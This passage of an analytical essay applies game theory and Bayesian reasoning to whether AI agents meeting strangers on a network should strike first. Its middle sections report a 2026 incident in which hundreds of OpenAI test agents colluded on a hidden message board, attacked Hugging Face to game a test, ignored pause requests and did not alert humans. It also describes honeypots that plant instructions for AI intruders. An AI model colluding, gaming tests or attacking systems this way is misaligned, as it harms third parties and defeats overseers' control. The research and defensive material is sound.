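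A deposit can meet this requirement if a third party that both agents trust, such as a cloud provider, holds it and keeps it after an attack. Suppose an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of being caught, and a peaceful agent has a 2 per cent chance of losing its deposit by mistake. A deposit of 8 then costs an attacker 4 on average, which cancels its gain from attacking, and costs a peaceful agent only 0.16. If peaceful agents lost their deposits as often as attackers, no deposit would separate the two. Giving up the tools needed for an attack could also work, since a peaceful agent would have little use for them, but the stranger would still have to check that the agent had kept no copies.

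Software agents can also show each other their code, which people and civilisations cannot do. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered players that each choose a program to act for them. Each program can read the other before it acts. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and cheats otherwise. If both players choose it, both earn 3. A player that switches to any other program earns at most 1. Neither has a reason to switch, so cooperation is an equilibrium even if the two meet only once.

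This program cheats any program written even slightly differently, so two honest agents from different makers would fail the test. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues, describes a more flexible program, which cooperates if it can prove mathematically that the other will cooperate with it. When two of these programs meet, each one's cooperation depends on the other's, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that each will find the proof, even if they are written differently.

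Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) replaces proof with simulation. His program usually simulates the other program and copies its response. To stop two such programs from simulating each other endlessly, each has a small chance of cooperating without running a simulation. If that chance is 5 per cent, two of them always cooperate, after about 20 nested simulations on average. A program that always cheats gets an average payoff of 1.2 against it, compared with 3 for cooperating.

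Agents built on language models are much harder to read than these short programs. Their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, their instructions and whatever they have just seen, and nobody can yet prove how they will act in every situation. Another agent could simulate one only if it had a copy, and handing over a copy also lets a hostile stranger rehearse attacks on it any number of times.

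An agent must also prove that the code it shows is the code it is running. A thief's agent could show an honest program while running a different one. Some processors can sign a fingerprint of the software loaded on them, so a stranger has to trust the chip's maker instead of the agent. But the fingerprint covers only the software on that machine at that moment. The operator may send the agent new instructions a minute later, or may be running a second, unseen agent elsewhere.

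## How many unseen agents one sighting implies

An agent that meets a stranger cannot tell whether the stranger is alone. If the number of unseen agents, *n*, is large, a strike that would otherwise be a sensible precaution can be a mistake. Jebari and Asker base their argument on the premise that one nearby civilisation suggests many unobserved ones. Whether it does depends on what the observer believed beforehand and how hard it looked.

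In one simple case the idea is wrong. Suppose agents arrive on a network independently of one another, an observer knows that there are 100 of them on average, and it has a 1 per cent chance of detecting each. It expects to miss 99. If it then detects one agent, it still expects 99 others, and it would expect the same 99 if it had detected three agents or none. (This holds exactly if the number of agents follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events.)

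In practice an observer rarely knows the average. A sighting is then evidence about the average, and a higher average means more unseen agents.

### A worked example

Suppose the average number of agents on a network is either 1 or 100, and an observer thinks 1 is 90 per cent likely. The observer searches once, with a 1 per cent chance of detecting each agent, and sees exactly one.

If the average is λ and the chance of detecting each agent is *d*, then

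P(exactly one seen) = λ*d* × e^(−λ*d*)

The probability of the sighting is 0.0099 on the sparse network and 0.368 on the crowded one, so the sighting is about 37 times as likely if the network is crowded. The observer starts with a probability of 0.1 that the network is crowded and 0.9 that it is sparse. By Bayes' theorem, the sighting raises the probability of a crowded network to (0.1 × 0.368)/(0.1 × 0.368 + 0.9 × 0.0099), or about 80 per cent. The expected number of unseen agents rises from about 11 to about 80.

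An update of this size can change whether an agent should strike. One example is the earlier extension of Ou's model with strikes that work 80 per cent of the time and unseen agents that each have a 5 per cent chance of destroying a striker but leave everyone else alone. An agent that kept its original beliefs about the network would strike if it put the chance of being attacked above 35 per cent, while one that updated its beliefs after the sighting would never strike.

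A sighting has less effect on an observer who strongly believes that agents are rare. If the observer initially gives the crowded network a probability of only 0.1 per cent, the same sighting raises it to 3.6 per cent, and the expected number of unseen agents rises from 1.1 to 4.5. The threshold for striking rises only slightly, from 0.25 to 0.29. The sighting makes the crowded network more likely than not only if the observer's initial probability is about 2.6 per cent or more.

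A thorough search can even reverse the inference. With the original 10 per cent prior, the results are as follows.

| Chance of detecting each agent | Probability of a crowded network after seeing exactly one | Expected number unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 91 |
| 1% | 80% | 80 |
| 2% | 61% | 60 |
| 5% | 7% | 8 |
| 10% | 0.06% | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

A search that covers 5 per cent of the crowded network should find about five agents, so finding only one is evidence that the network is sparse. If a search covers the whole network and finds one agent, there are no others.

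These figures assume that the search is over. Grimaldi and Marcy (2018), in *Bayesian approach to SETI*, distinguish between detecting exactly one signal in a finished survey and detecting at least one so far. An agent that meets a stranger before searching anywhere else is in the second position and should use the probability 1 − e^(−λ*d*). With a 10 per cent chance of detecting each agent, the probability of a crowded network is then 54 per cent instead of 0.06 per cent. An agent that meets a stranger early therefore has good reason to finish searching before it decides anything, if the stranger gives it time.

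### One inhabited planet among ten billion

Astronomers have done this calculation for life on other planets. In *Quantifying the information impact of future searches for exoplanetary biosignatures*, Balbi and Grimaldi (2020) asked what detecting life on one planet, from the gases in its atmosphere, would imply about the rest of the galaxy. They assume 10 billion potentially habitable planets in the Milky Way and a search out to 100 light years, which covers about 3,500 of them. The average number of planets in the galaxy with detectable signs of life, besides Earth, is unknown, so they let it range from 0.00001 (one such planet in 100,000 galaxies like this one) to 100 million.

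They consider three starting views. An optimist spreads belief evenly over the whole range, which puts nearly all of it on large numbers. A neutral observer gives every factor of ten the same probability, and a pessimist strongly favours small numbers. Their formulas give these probabilities that the average is above 100,000:

| Starting view | Before the search | One found after checking every planet in range | One found after checking very few |
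|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 99.9% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Neutral | 23% | 97% | 99.9% |
| Pessimist | One in ten billion | 11% | 23% |

The neutral observer's change of mind is the paper's main result. Balbi and Grimaldi also say that a single detection would significantly affect a pessimist. It does, by a factor of about a billion, but the pessimist still thinks life is unlikely to be common. After a complete search that finds one inhabited planet, the pessimist gives even odds that the average is below about four. Jebari and Asker's inference would therefore persuade a neutral civilisation much more easily than one with strong reasons to think life is rare.

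When astronomers have checked hardly any planets, the neutral observer's expected number in the last column is half of whatever maximum the calculation allows, which here is 50 million. A different maximum would change the answer in proportion.

False alarms also weaken the inference, and Balbi and Grimaldi found that they matter much more than missed detections. In the network example, if the observer's detector has a 10 per cent chance of raising a false alarm during the search, a single alarm makes a crowded network 27 per cent likely instead of 80 per cent.

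Grimaldi and Marcy calculate that finding one radio transmitter about as powerful as the Arecibo radar within roughly 1,000 light years would almost certainly mean that more than 100 similar signals typically cross the Earth undiscovered. This calculation also starts from fairly neutral beliefs.

Anders Sandberg explains that uncertainty about how easily life begins covers at least 100 orders of magnitude. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), which he wrote with Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, presents a model of present knowledge that gives a 53 per cent chance that humanity is alone in the Milky Way. The model's average number of civilisations is 27 million, but the median is about one. This average is nearly useless to an agent deciding whether to strike, because a small chance that a huge number of civilisations exist deters very little.

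### Why the first agent seen is a poor sample

The first agent an observer detects is likely to be an easy one to detect. *The Eschatian Hypothesis* (Kipping, 2025) gives several examples from astronomy. The first planets astronomers confirmed outside the solar system orbit a pulsar, a kind of dead star, but only eight of the 6,052 planets known outside it in December 2025 orbit pulsars. Seven of the 22 known before 2000 were hot Jupiters, giant planets very close to their stars, but fewer than 1 per cent of Sun-like stars have one. About a third of the stars visible to the naked eye are giants, but giants make up less than 1 per cent of all stars.

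Kipping expects the first alien civilisation that humans detect to be unusually "loud" in the same way, and possibly in a brief, unstable or final phase. In his model, the ratio of loud to quiet civilisations among those detected is roughly

(fraction of time spent loud) × (loud brightness ÷ quiet brightness)^(3/2)

The power of 3/2 comes from geometry, since a brighter source is visible throughout a larger volume of space. If civilisations are loud for a millionth of the time, most detections will be of loud ones once they are more than 10,000 times as bright as quiet ones.

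The bias can also arise in a computer network, which has no such geometry. Suppose one agent in a hundred is careless and has a 50 per cent chance of being noticed, while each careful agent has a 0.1 per cent chance. About 83 per cent of the agents an observer notices will be careless.

The estimate of *n* also depends on how loud the observed agent is. An observer that can detect half of all careless agents and has found only one has probably missed about one more. The sighting is almost no evidence of how many careful agents exist, unless the observer already knows the ratio of careful to careless agents. Finding a quiet agent by luck is much stronger evidence that there are many unseen agents.

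Agents that last longer are also easier to find. *Contact Inequality* (Kipping, Frank and Scharf, 2020) assumes that a civilisation's chance of being detected is proportional to how long it lasts, and that lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few very long ones. Detected civilisations are then twice as old, on average, as civilisations in general. The paper compares this to an old forest, where trees that live a thousand years might be 1 per cent of all the trees that ever grow but 10 per cent of those standing at any moment. The result would reverse if longer-lived civilisations hid so well that their total chance of detection was lower than that of shorter-lived ones.

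The two papers seem to conflict, since one predicts an old civilisation and the other perhaps a dying one. They differ over what makes a civilisation visible, and what makes a software agent visible depends on the detector. Suppose 99 agents each run for six minutes a day and one runs for ten hours. A snapshot of running processes at a random moment is about as likely to catch the long-running agent as it is to catch any of the other 99 combined. An alarm for unusual behaviour will instead tend to catch the agents that behave unusually, however briefly they run.

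Neither kind of detector gives a fair sample of agents' intentions. If 10 per cent of agents are hostile, and hiding gives them a 1 per cent chance of being detected while peaceful agents have a 10 per cent chance, only about 1 per cent of the agents an observer sees will be hostile. If attacks trigger detection, nearly all the agents seen may be hostile. Jebari and Asker's argument requires the first stranger to indicate that others exist, and a biased sample may be enough for that. Assuming that the others behave like the first would be much riskier.

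### Can the observer count itself?

An agent that has met one stranger knows of two agents if it counts itself. Counting itself may bias its estimate, because it could never have observed a network with no agents. Sandberg raises the same problem about the early appearance of life on Earth, which may be weaker evidence than it looks that life starts easily, because observers on Earth were bound to find life there. Balbi and Grimaldi leave the Earth out of their count. Kipping and colleagues use humanity as a data point, mainly to show that a technological civilisation can last at least as long as ours has.

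The choice makes a large difference. In the example above, suppose the observer is itself one of the agents on the network and has not yet observed anything else. If it ignores its own existence, the probability of a crowded network stays at 10 per cent. If it uses only the fact that at least one agent exists, the probability is 15 per cent. Some philosophers would have it weight each possibility by the number of agents it contains, a rule known as the self-indication assumption, which raises the probability to 92 per cent.

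A coin toss illustrates the argument for this rule. An operator tosses a coin, launches one agent on heads and a hundred on tails, and asks each agent how the coin fell. If every agent answers "tails", 99 per cent of the answers over many tosses are right. Critics reply that the coin still lands heads half the time, and that the rule would make an agent almost certain that millions of others exist merely because someone had proposed a theory in which they do.

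Philosophers still disagree about the self-indication assumption, which weakens any argument for restraint that depends on it. Jebari and Asker's inference doesn't depend on it, because seeing another civilisation is ordinary evidence. An AI agent may also be able to avoid the question by reading the records of its own launch.

### Copies launched together

The calculations so far treat agents as independent, apart from their shared average, but operators often launch AI agents in groups. In a report on detecting AI attackers, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) describe a campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025, in which a group the company believed was backed by the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code agent against about thirty organisations at once. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect that attackers could eventually pursue thousands of targets in parallel.

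One sighting can imply many agents even if the observer knows exactly how often operators launch them. Suppose nine launches in ten start a single agent and the tenth starts a hundred copies. Ten launches then produce 109 agents, 100 of them from the same launch. An agent the observer meets at random has a 92 per cent chance of being one of those hundred, and the observer should expect, on average, about 91 other agents from the same launch.

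Those siblings all have the same operator, so the sighting is evidence of many agents but not of many independent parties. Balbi and Grimaldi studied a similar problem with panspermia, the possibility that life spreads from planet to planet. If it does, an inhabited planet near the Earth may only show that life has spread through the neighbourhood. In their model, spreading over about 1,000 light years could weaken the inference so much that a nearby detection no longer favoured the optimist's view over the neutral observer's.

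If all hundred copies make the same noisy mistake on the same network, an alarm that catches one should catch most of the others. So a single detection suggests that the rest are somewhere else or don't exist.

### Attempts to count hidden agents

Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that policymakers have no empirical basis for judging the size of the threat from attacking agents. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024), from the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, is one of the few direct attempts to count such agents. Reworr and Volkov put decoy servers at ten internet addresses in various countries and planted instructions to language models in the text that an intruder would see. A conventional attack script would ignore the instructions. A person might follow them but would need several seconds to read and type, whereas the agents that Reworr and Volkov tested typically answered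 within 1.7 seconds.

In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible AI agents. One took more than ten seconds over many of its commands, so it was probably a person. By December 2025, the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 attempts. Fourteen of these had followed the planted instructions, and three of those had also answered fast enough to count as confirmed agents.

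*Hunting for AI Hackers*, the project's early write-up on the forum LessWrong, interpreted its first counts as a sign that criminals had only begun to use such agents for mass attacks. That seems right for this kind of target at that time. Even if the planted instructions fooled only one agent in a hundred, the 14 possible agents would represent 1,400 attempts, fewer than one in 10,000 of the total. But agents could make up a larger share of attackers than of attempts, since a single address made 156,368 attempts. Reworr and Volkov also point out that their decoys would miss attackers who concentrate on well-guarded systems.

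The method may also become less reliable over time. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist planted instructions, and that some attacking agents can recognise and avoid decoys. A count based on easily fooled agents could therefore fall while the real number rises. Pasquini and colleagues instead built decoys that an agent has to interact with to reach its goal, for example by writing a short explanation of a change, and used the results to identify the model behind the agent.

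Agents that don't hide are easier to measure. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) reports figures from the security company Human Security, which analysed more than a quadrillion internet interactions from 2025. Traffic from AI agents and AI-controlled browsers grew very quickly but was still a tiny percentage of the total. Traffic is only a rough guide to the number of agents, because one busy agent can produce as much traffic as a thousand idle ones.

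Biologists estimate hidden populations from repeat sightings. They might mark 20 fish, release them, and later catch 25 and find marks on five. Since a fifth of the second catch was marked, the 20 marked fish were probably about a fifth of the population, or 100 fish in all. An agent could make the same kind of estimate by checking how many of the strangers in its logs on one day appear again on another.

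Palisade's 14 possible agents came from seven addresses. Two addresses made four attempts each, one made two, and four made one. Ecologists estimate how many species they have missed with a formula by the statistician Anne Chao, which divides the square of the number seen once by twice the number seen twice. For these addresses it gives 4²/2 = 8 unseen, or 15 in total, while a version adjusted for small samples gives ten in total. Two of the seven addresses are almost identical and may belong to one operator. Treating them as one raises the adjusted estimate to 12, even though it removes an address from the data. With so few sightings, none of these figures is very reliable, and they cover only attackers that would fall for this trap. The three confirmed agents came from three different addresses, so they provide no repeat sightings for an estimate.

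The larger difficulty is that repeat sightings give a correct count only if the observer can recognise an agent it has seen before. If the five marked fish were agents instead, and four of them had come back under new names, the observer would recognise only one and estimate a population of 500, which is too high. If several agents share one address, the observer counts them as one and the estimate is too low.

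Identifying the model behind an agent, as Pasquini and colleagues do, only partly helps to establish whether two agents share an operator. Two agents that run on the same model may belong to unrelated people who use the same product. One operator may also use several models. In an attack on Mexican government systems and water utilities that researchers discovered in February 2026, the attacker combined OpenAI's GPT models with Claude, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues.

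## Whether the unseen agents are witnesses, allies or copies

An agent that meets one stranger may correctly infer that thirty more agents are nearby, but it can't decide whether to strike from that number alone. The thirty might punish an attacker, avenge the stranger, or finish off whoever survives the fight. They might also all be copies of the stranger that follow one operator's orders. Jebari and Asker's argument for restraint works best if the unseen agents are separate parties that have each left the others alone.

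### Four kinds of neighbour

The earlier extension of Ou's model can show how much the relation matters. As before, strikes work 80 per cent of the time, and each unseen agent that joins a fight has a 5 per cent chance of destroying its target. Copies all act or all stay out, so for them the 5 per cent is the chance that the whole group acts, in which case the target is always destroyed. The table gives the threshold for *r*, the probability of being attacked, above which a lone agent does better to strike the stranger first. With no unseen agents, the threshold is 0.20.

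| The unseen agents are | Ten of them | Thirty of them |
|---|---|---|
| Independent onlookers that punish whoever strikes first | 0.62 | Never strike |
| Allies that avenge the stranger and join its attacks | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Rivals that attack whoever survives a fight | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Copies of the stranger that act as one | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Of these four groups, only independent onlookers can make a first strike a mistake even for an agent that is certain to be attacked. They leave an agent alone if it does not strike first, so such an agent has no need to hide from them. If they pass on what they see, the agent also has a reason to deal honestly with the stranger, since future partners would hear about any cheating.

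Allies deter a lone agent almost as well, but they also embolden the stranger. With thirty allies joining in, the stranger's attack works 96 per cent of the time, and its threshold for striking falls from 0.20 to 0.04. If one agent in ten is hostile, even a peaceful stranger with that much support is frightened enough to strike. A lone agent that works this out should strike too, because the stranger is now certain to attack. Allies also make hiding harder. If the stranger and ten allies each have a 5 per cent chance of noticing a hidden agent, and they share what they know, the group finds it 43 per cent of the time. On the other hand, a bargain with one ally may bind the rest.

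If rivals would exploit a fight between two neighbouring agents, both neighbours have a reason to avoid one. An agent that expects to be attacked may still strike first, because it will be in a fight either way and does better by starting it. The neighbours gain from cooperating and from keeping any quarrel quiet. But a rival profits from provoking a fight, for instance by forging a threat from one neighbour to the other. A third agent that stays hidden while two others fight may be in the best position.

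If the unseen agents are copies, their number hardly matters. Raising the chance that the group acts from 5 to 90 per cent raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.93, whether there are three copies or three thousand. Hiding also works against all the copies or none, since a disguise that fools one will probably fool the others.

Copies are easier to learn about than unrelated agents, which helps an agent decide whether to cooperate. Suppose one design in ten is hostile, and a hostile agent reveals its hostility in one meeting out of five. After peaceful meetings with ten copies of one design, the chance that the eleventh is hostile falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. Peaceful meetings with ten unrelated agents would leave the chance for the eleventh at 10 per cent. This test can fail because an operator can order every copy to behave well until a certain day.

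### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an "autonomous AI agent system". The company had recorded more than 17,000 actions across a "swarm" of temporary computing environments. It did not know which AI model was responsible or who was running it, and it did not say how many agents were involved.

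OpenAI, the operator, found out separately. Its monitoring raised an alert about its own systems on 19 July, and its staff connected the alert to Hugging Face the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that they learned OpenAI was responsible when they asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that it had already done so. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. The announcement didn't say how many agents were involved either.

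The agents' origin was public, but people still pictured one or two intruders. On 29 July, the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) described "two autonomous OpenAI agents", apparently counting each of the two models as one agent. Hugging Face's staff wrote of "the agent" in a reconstruction quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). On 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI first disclosed that the agents had shared a secret message board, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

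The numbers of agents involved came out on 26 August, 41 days after the victim's first disclosure. OpenAI had let in three outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them communicated on the board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

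The operator had missed an earlier chance to make the same inference. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know that such a board existed.

### What the unseen agents did

A victim that correctly inferred a crowd from one intruder would still have been wrong to expect the crowd to hold the intruder back. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in, some perhaps only briefly. Participation rose rapidly from about 20 per cent after one agent confirmed an early success.

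Dam and Korhonen both argue that a visible strike endangers the attacker because others may respond to it. Here the strike attracted recruits. Suppose ten onlookers join the attacker instead of punishing it, and each has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding if the first strike fails. A strike that would work 30 per cent of the time alone then works 58 per cent of the time, and the threshold for striking drops from 0.70 to 0.42.

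A large conspiracy among people is risky because any member can expose it. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning for cases where an agent thought of alerting a human. They found between three and six, and none of those agents did so. If the agents had been independent witnesses, each with a 5 per cent chance of reporting the attack, the chance of sixty of them all staying silent would have been only about 5 per cent. A few agents saw no easy way to reach anybody, which explains some of the silence. Others raised their concerns on the message board, as if it were the authority.

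The agents did not all agree. One called the activity malicious in its reasoning and decided to avoid it. OpenAI describes others that withdrew and some that took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Agents also obstructed each other, and some ignored requests to pause. But objections rarely changed what an agent did. One agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to a real company, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

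Tens of thousands of other agents apparently never found the board. Hugging Face did not see them either, and they had the same operator, but they neither helped nor hindered the attack. The board mostly attracted agents whose test questions were very hard or impossible, so its members' behavior was not representative of what all the copies would have done.

### Why the copies helped each other

Reputation and trade explain little of this cooperation. Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit exchanges of favours and noticed no agents trying to free-ride on the others' work. They had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as wanting information about how the test was scored or access to the scoring program, 25 as following an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. An agent could have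 several motives, and the investigators did not check the labels in detail.

The agents therefore had a common aim for most of the incident, although their individual tasks differed. OpenAI suggests that training also played a part. It trains some agents to work together on a shared task, and it believes this habit spread to agents that were supposed to work alone. Agents from other companies have also reportedly set up improvised message boards, so the behaviour may not be specific to OpenAI's models.

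Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test so that others could learn how it worked. One that still had a large compute budget was reluctant at first, but it believed an earlier mistake had already spoiled its result, and it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." With so little left to lose, it would hardly have feared a threat of deletion, even one that would work well against an agent acting for itself. To deter such a group, a defender would have to threaten what the whole group wants.

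Having a common operator was also a weakness. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment. By then, all eleven agents that an AI analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed the agents but do not know which one. The attack had already weakened considerably when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. A defender that can reach the operator may be able to stop hundreds of copies at once, but Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were.

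*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with compatible aims get in each other's way. In conflict, agents with different aims fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them not to. The July incident was mainly collusion, with some miscoordination inside the group.

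Hammond and colleagues also warn that agents built alike may fail alike. In the incident, for example, the agents already had a way to produce the answers the test asked for, but they believed that an automated judge would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such judge. Hundreds of agents attacked another company to get around it, and having so many agents did not correct the mistake. It is hard to say how much of this was due to their common origin, since they had also read the same published description of the test and each other's messages about it. They could correct one another when new data arrived, as they did with a mistaken forecast of when their computers would next reset.

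The evidence has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI set the scope of their work and could remove non-public information from their account. The transcripts were so long that instances of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The investigators admit that they could not rule out deception by these instances, which were copies of a model that had taken part in the incident.

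### Expecting the other to choose as you do

Similar agents may also cooperate when they want different things, if each expects the other to make the same choice. A psychological theory called subjective expected relative similarity (SERS) turns this into a rule. Let *s* be an agent's estimate of the probability that its partner will choose as it does. With the payoffs of the trading example (3 each if both are honest, 1 each if both cheat, and 5 for a cheat whose honest partner gets 0), the expected payoffs are

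honesty: 3*s*

cheating: *s* + 5(1 − *s*) = 5 − 4*s*

Honesty has the higher expected payoff when *s* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. An agent that is 90 per cent sure of a matching choice expects 2.7 from honesty and 1.4 from cheating. The rule favours cooperation here even though the prisoner's dilemma is played only once, with no reputation, punishment or shared code. The corresponding threshold in the stag hunt described at the start is 60 per cent.

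Supporters of the theory report that it predicts people's choices in one-off games, and they have applied it to contact with extraterrestrials. They generated 100,000 two-player games with random payoffs and varied how similar each side believed the other to be. Humans did best on average when they assumed a 50 per cent chance that both sides would make the same choice and the extraterrestrials assumed 100 per cent. They recommend sending neutral images that suggest complete similarity and leaving out human goals, biology and history, which might reveal differences.

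This advice can lead humans to betray a cooperative partner. Assuming a 50 per cent chance means choosing the best reply to even odds, which is the risk-dominant choice in the stag hunt. In the trading example, humans following the advice would persuade the other side to be honest and then cheat it. In the stag hunt, they would strike a partner that holds back and earn 3 when they could have had 4. The proponents suggest that humans use more cautious rules, such as choosing the option with the best worst case, but under that rule humans would still cheat in the first game and strike in the second. The proponents also recognise that extraterrestrials might signal similarity for strategic reasons. An agent of unknown origin that announces "I run on the same model as you" deserves the same suspicion, and even if the claim is true, the agent may be working for a thief.

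### Is a matching choice a reason to cooperate?

The main objection to SERS is that similarity gives agents no influence over each other. If two copies choose separately, neither can change what the other does, and each earns more by cheating whatever the other chooses. Under causal decision theory, which judges an act by its effects, each should therefore cheat.

Evidential decision theory judges an act by what the agent should expect if it performs it. An agent that is honest learns that its copy is probably honest too, so it should expect nearly 3, whereas an agent that cheats should expect only a little more than 1. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this is the same dispute as Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has already filled a box or left it empty according to its forecast of the player's choice. Lewis thought the causal answer was right in both.

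Defenders of the evidential answer note that pairs of copies who accept it end up richer than pairs who don't. Causal theorists reply that the comparison is unfair, because a causal reasoner's copy was going to cheat anyway, and honesty would only have reduced the reasoner's own payoff to 0. They add that an act being good news is a poor reason to choose it. If a gene caused both cancer and a liking for tobacco, and smoking itself were harmless, giving up smoking would be good news about one's genes but would not prevent the disease. One evidential reply is that a person who already notices the craving learns nothing more about their genes from the decision to smoke. Two copies working through the same problem do learn something from their decisions, since neither knows where the reasoning will lead until it has finished.

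The evidential argument is stronger than SERS in one respect, because it depends on what each choice indicates about the other, not just on how often the two match. Suppose two agents run on the same model, and each chooses partly at random. The model is honest either 90 per cent of the time or 10 per cent of the time, and the agents think these equally likely. Their choices match 82 per cent of the time. An agent that is honest has an 82 per cent chance of an honest partner, compared with 18 per cent for one that cheats. Honesty is then worth 2.46 and cheating 1.72.

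Suppose both agents know that the model is honest 90 per cent of the time. Their choices still match 82 per cent of the time, so SERS still recommends honesty. But an agent can no longer infer anything about its partner from its own choice, because the partner is honest 90 per cent of the time either way. Cheating is worth 4.6 and honesty 2.7, so both decision theories recommend cheating. This reason for cooperating with a copy may weaken as an agent learns more about how its own model behaves.

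The dispute matters less in the stag hunt, where restraint is the best reply to restraint. An agent that finds itself inclined to hold back, and thinks its copy probably is too, can hold back on purely causal grounds. But if it finds itself inclined to strike, the same reasoning supports an attack, so similarity alone doesn't ensure peace between causal reasoners. An evidential reasoner has a further reason for restraint, because it compares the 4 it would get if both copies hold back with the 2 it would get if both strike.

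Copies can also diverge once their situations differ. A network's long-standing resident and a newcomer may run on the same model, but they have different instructions and reasons for fear. The resident's decision to hold back is weak evidence of what the newcomer will do if it believes it is about to lose access.

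## Whether an attack can be seen and traced

Witnesses can deter an attacker only if they notice the attack and blame the right agent for it. The earlier extension of Ou's model included both conditions in a single figure, the 5 per cent chance that an unseen agent destroys an attacker. That figure could be the product of a 50 per cent chance of noticing the attack, a 20 per cent chance of then blaming the right agent, and a 50 per cent chance of then destroying it.

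Doubling either of the first two chances has the same effect on the striker. With five unseen agents and strikes that work 80 per cent of the time, it raises the threshold for striking from 0.44 to 0.63. But a witness that blames the wrong agent may destroy an agent that held back, whereas one that notices nothing harms nobody. Mistaken blame therefore makes restraint more dangerous as well as making attacks safer.

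### Missed attacks, false alarms and wrong suspects

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) gives examples of each kind of mistake from attacks on computer networks. The Stuxnet worm made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant malfunction for more than a year, while the Iranians suspected faulty parts, poor engineering or sabotage by insiders. In 1998, American investigators traced intrusions into military networks to Abu Dhabi and at first blamed Iraq, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In 2018, the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attack to the FBI, but it was a test by hackers the party's Michigan branch had hired.

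Software agents could easily make the same mistakes. A process that another agent has killed looks much like one that has crashed, and an agent whose password stops working may assume it has expired. A victim may also notice an attack without knowing where it came from, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.

### One suspect and ten suspects

Baliga and colleagues model several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker, chosen at random, gets a chance to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, which may indicate that nothing unusual has happened, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom.

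An agent loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it, whether or not it attacked. It therefore attacks when its gain from attacking is greater than the resulting increase in the risk of retaliation. If that risk is 10 per cent when it does nothing and 30 per cent when it attacks, it attacks when its gain is above 0.2.

The defender gains *y* by retaliating against the guilty party and loses 1 − *y* by retaliating against an innocent one, so it retaliates when the probability that a suspect is guilty is above 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.25, the defender has to be more than 75 per cent sure of the suspect's guilt.

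Suppose an attack happens 25 per cent of the time. The defender's alarm goes off in 80 per cent of attacks and in 5 per cent of quiet periods, but it doesn't identify the attacker. With only one possible attacker, there is an 84 per cent chance that it is guilty when the alarm goes off, and the defender retaliates. If ten agents are equally likely to have attacked, the chance for each is only 8.4 per cent, and the defender does nothing. All ten can then attack at every opportunity. Even if that doubles the number of attacks, the chance that any given agent is guilty after an alarm rises to only 9.4 per cent.

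Evidence about the culprit helps, but it has to be stronger when there are more suspects. Suppose a clue always fits the guilty agent and fits each innocent agent 10 per cent of the time by coincidence. The defender knows an attack has happened and has checked one agent, which fits the clue.

| Possible attackers | Probability that a given one is guilty, without a clue | Probability that the agent that fits the clue is guilty |
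|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 91% |
| 10 | 10% | 53% |
| 30 | 3% | 26% |
| 100 | 1% | 9% |

To be 75 per cent sure which of a hundred possible attackers is responsible, the defender needs a clue that fits no more than about one innocent agent in 300. It could also rule out some of the other suspects by checking them, but only those it has found.

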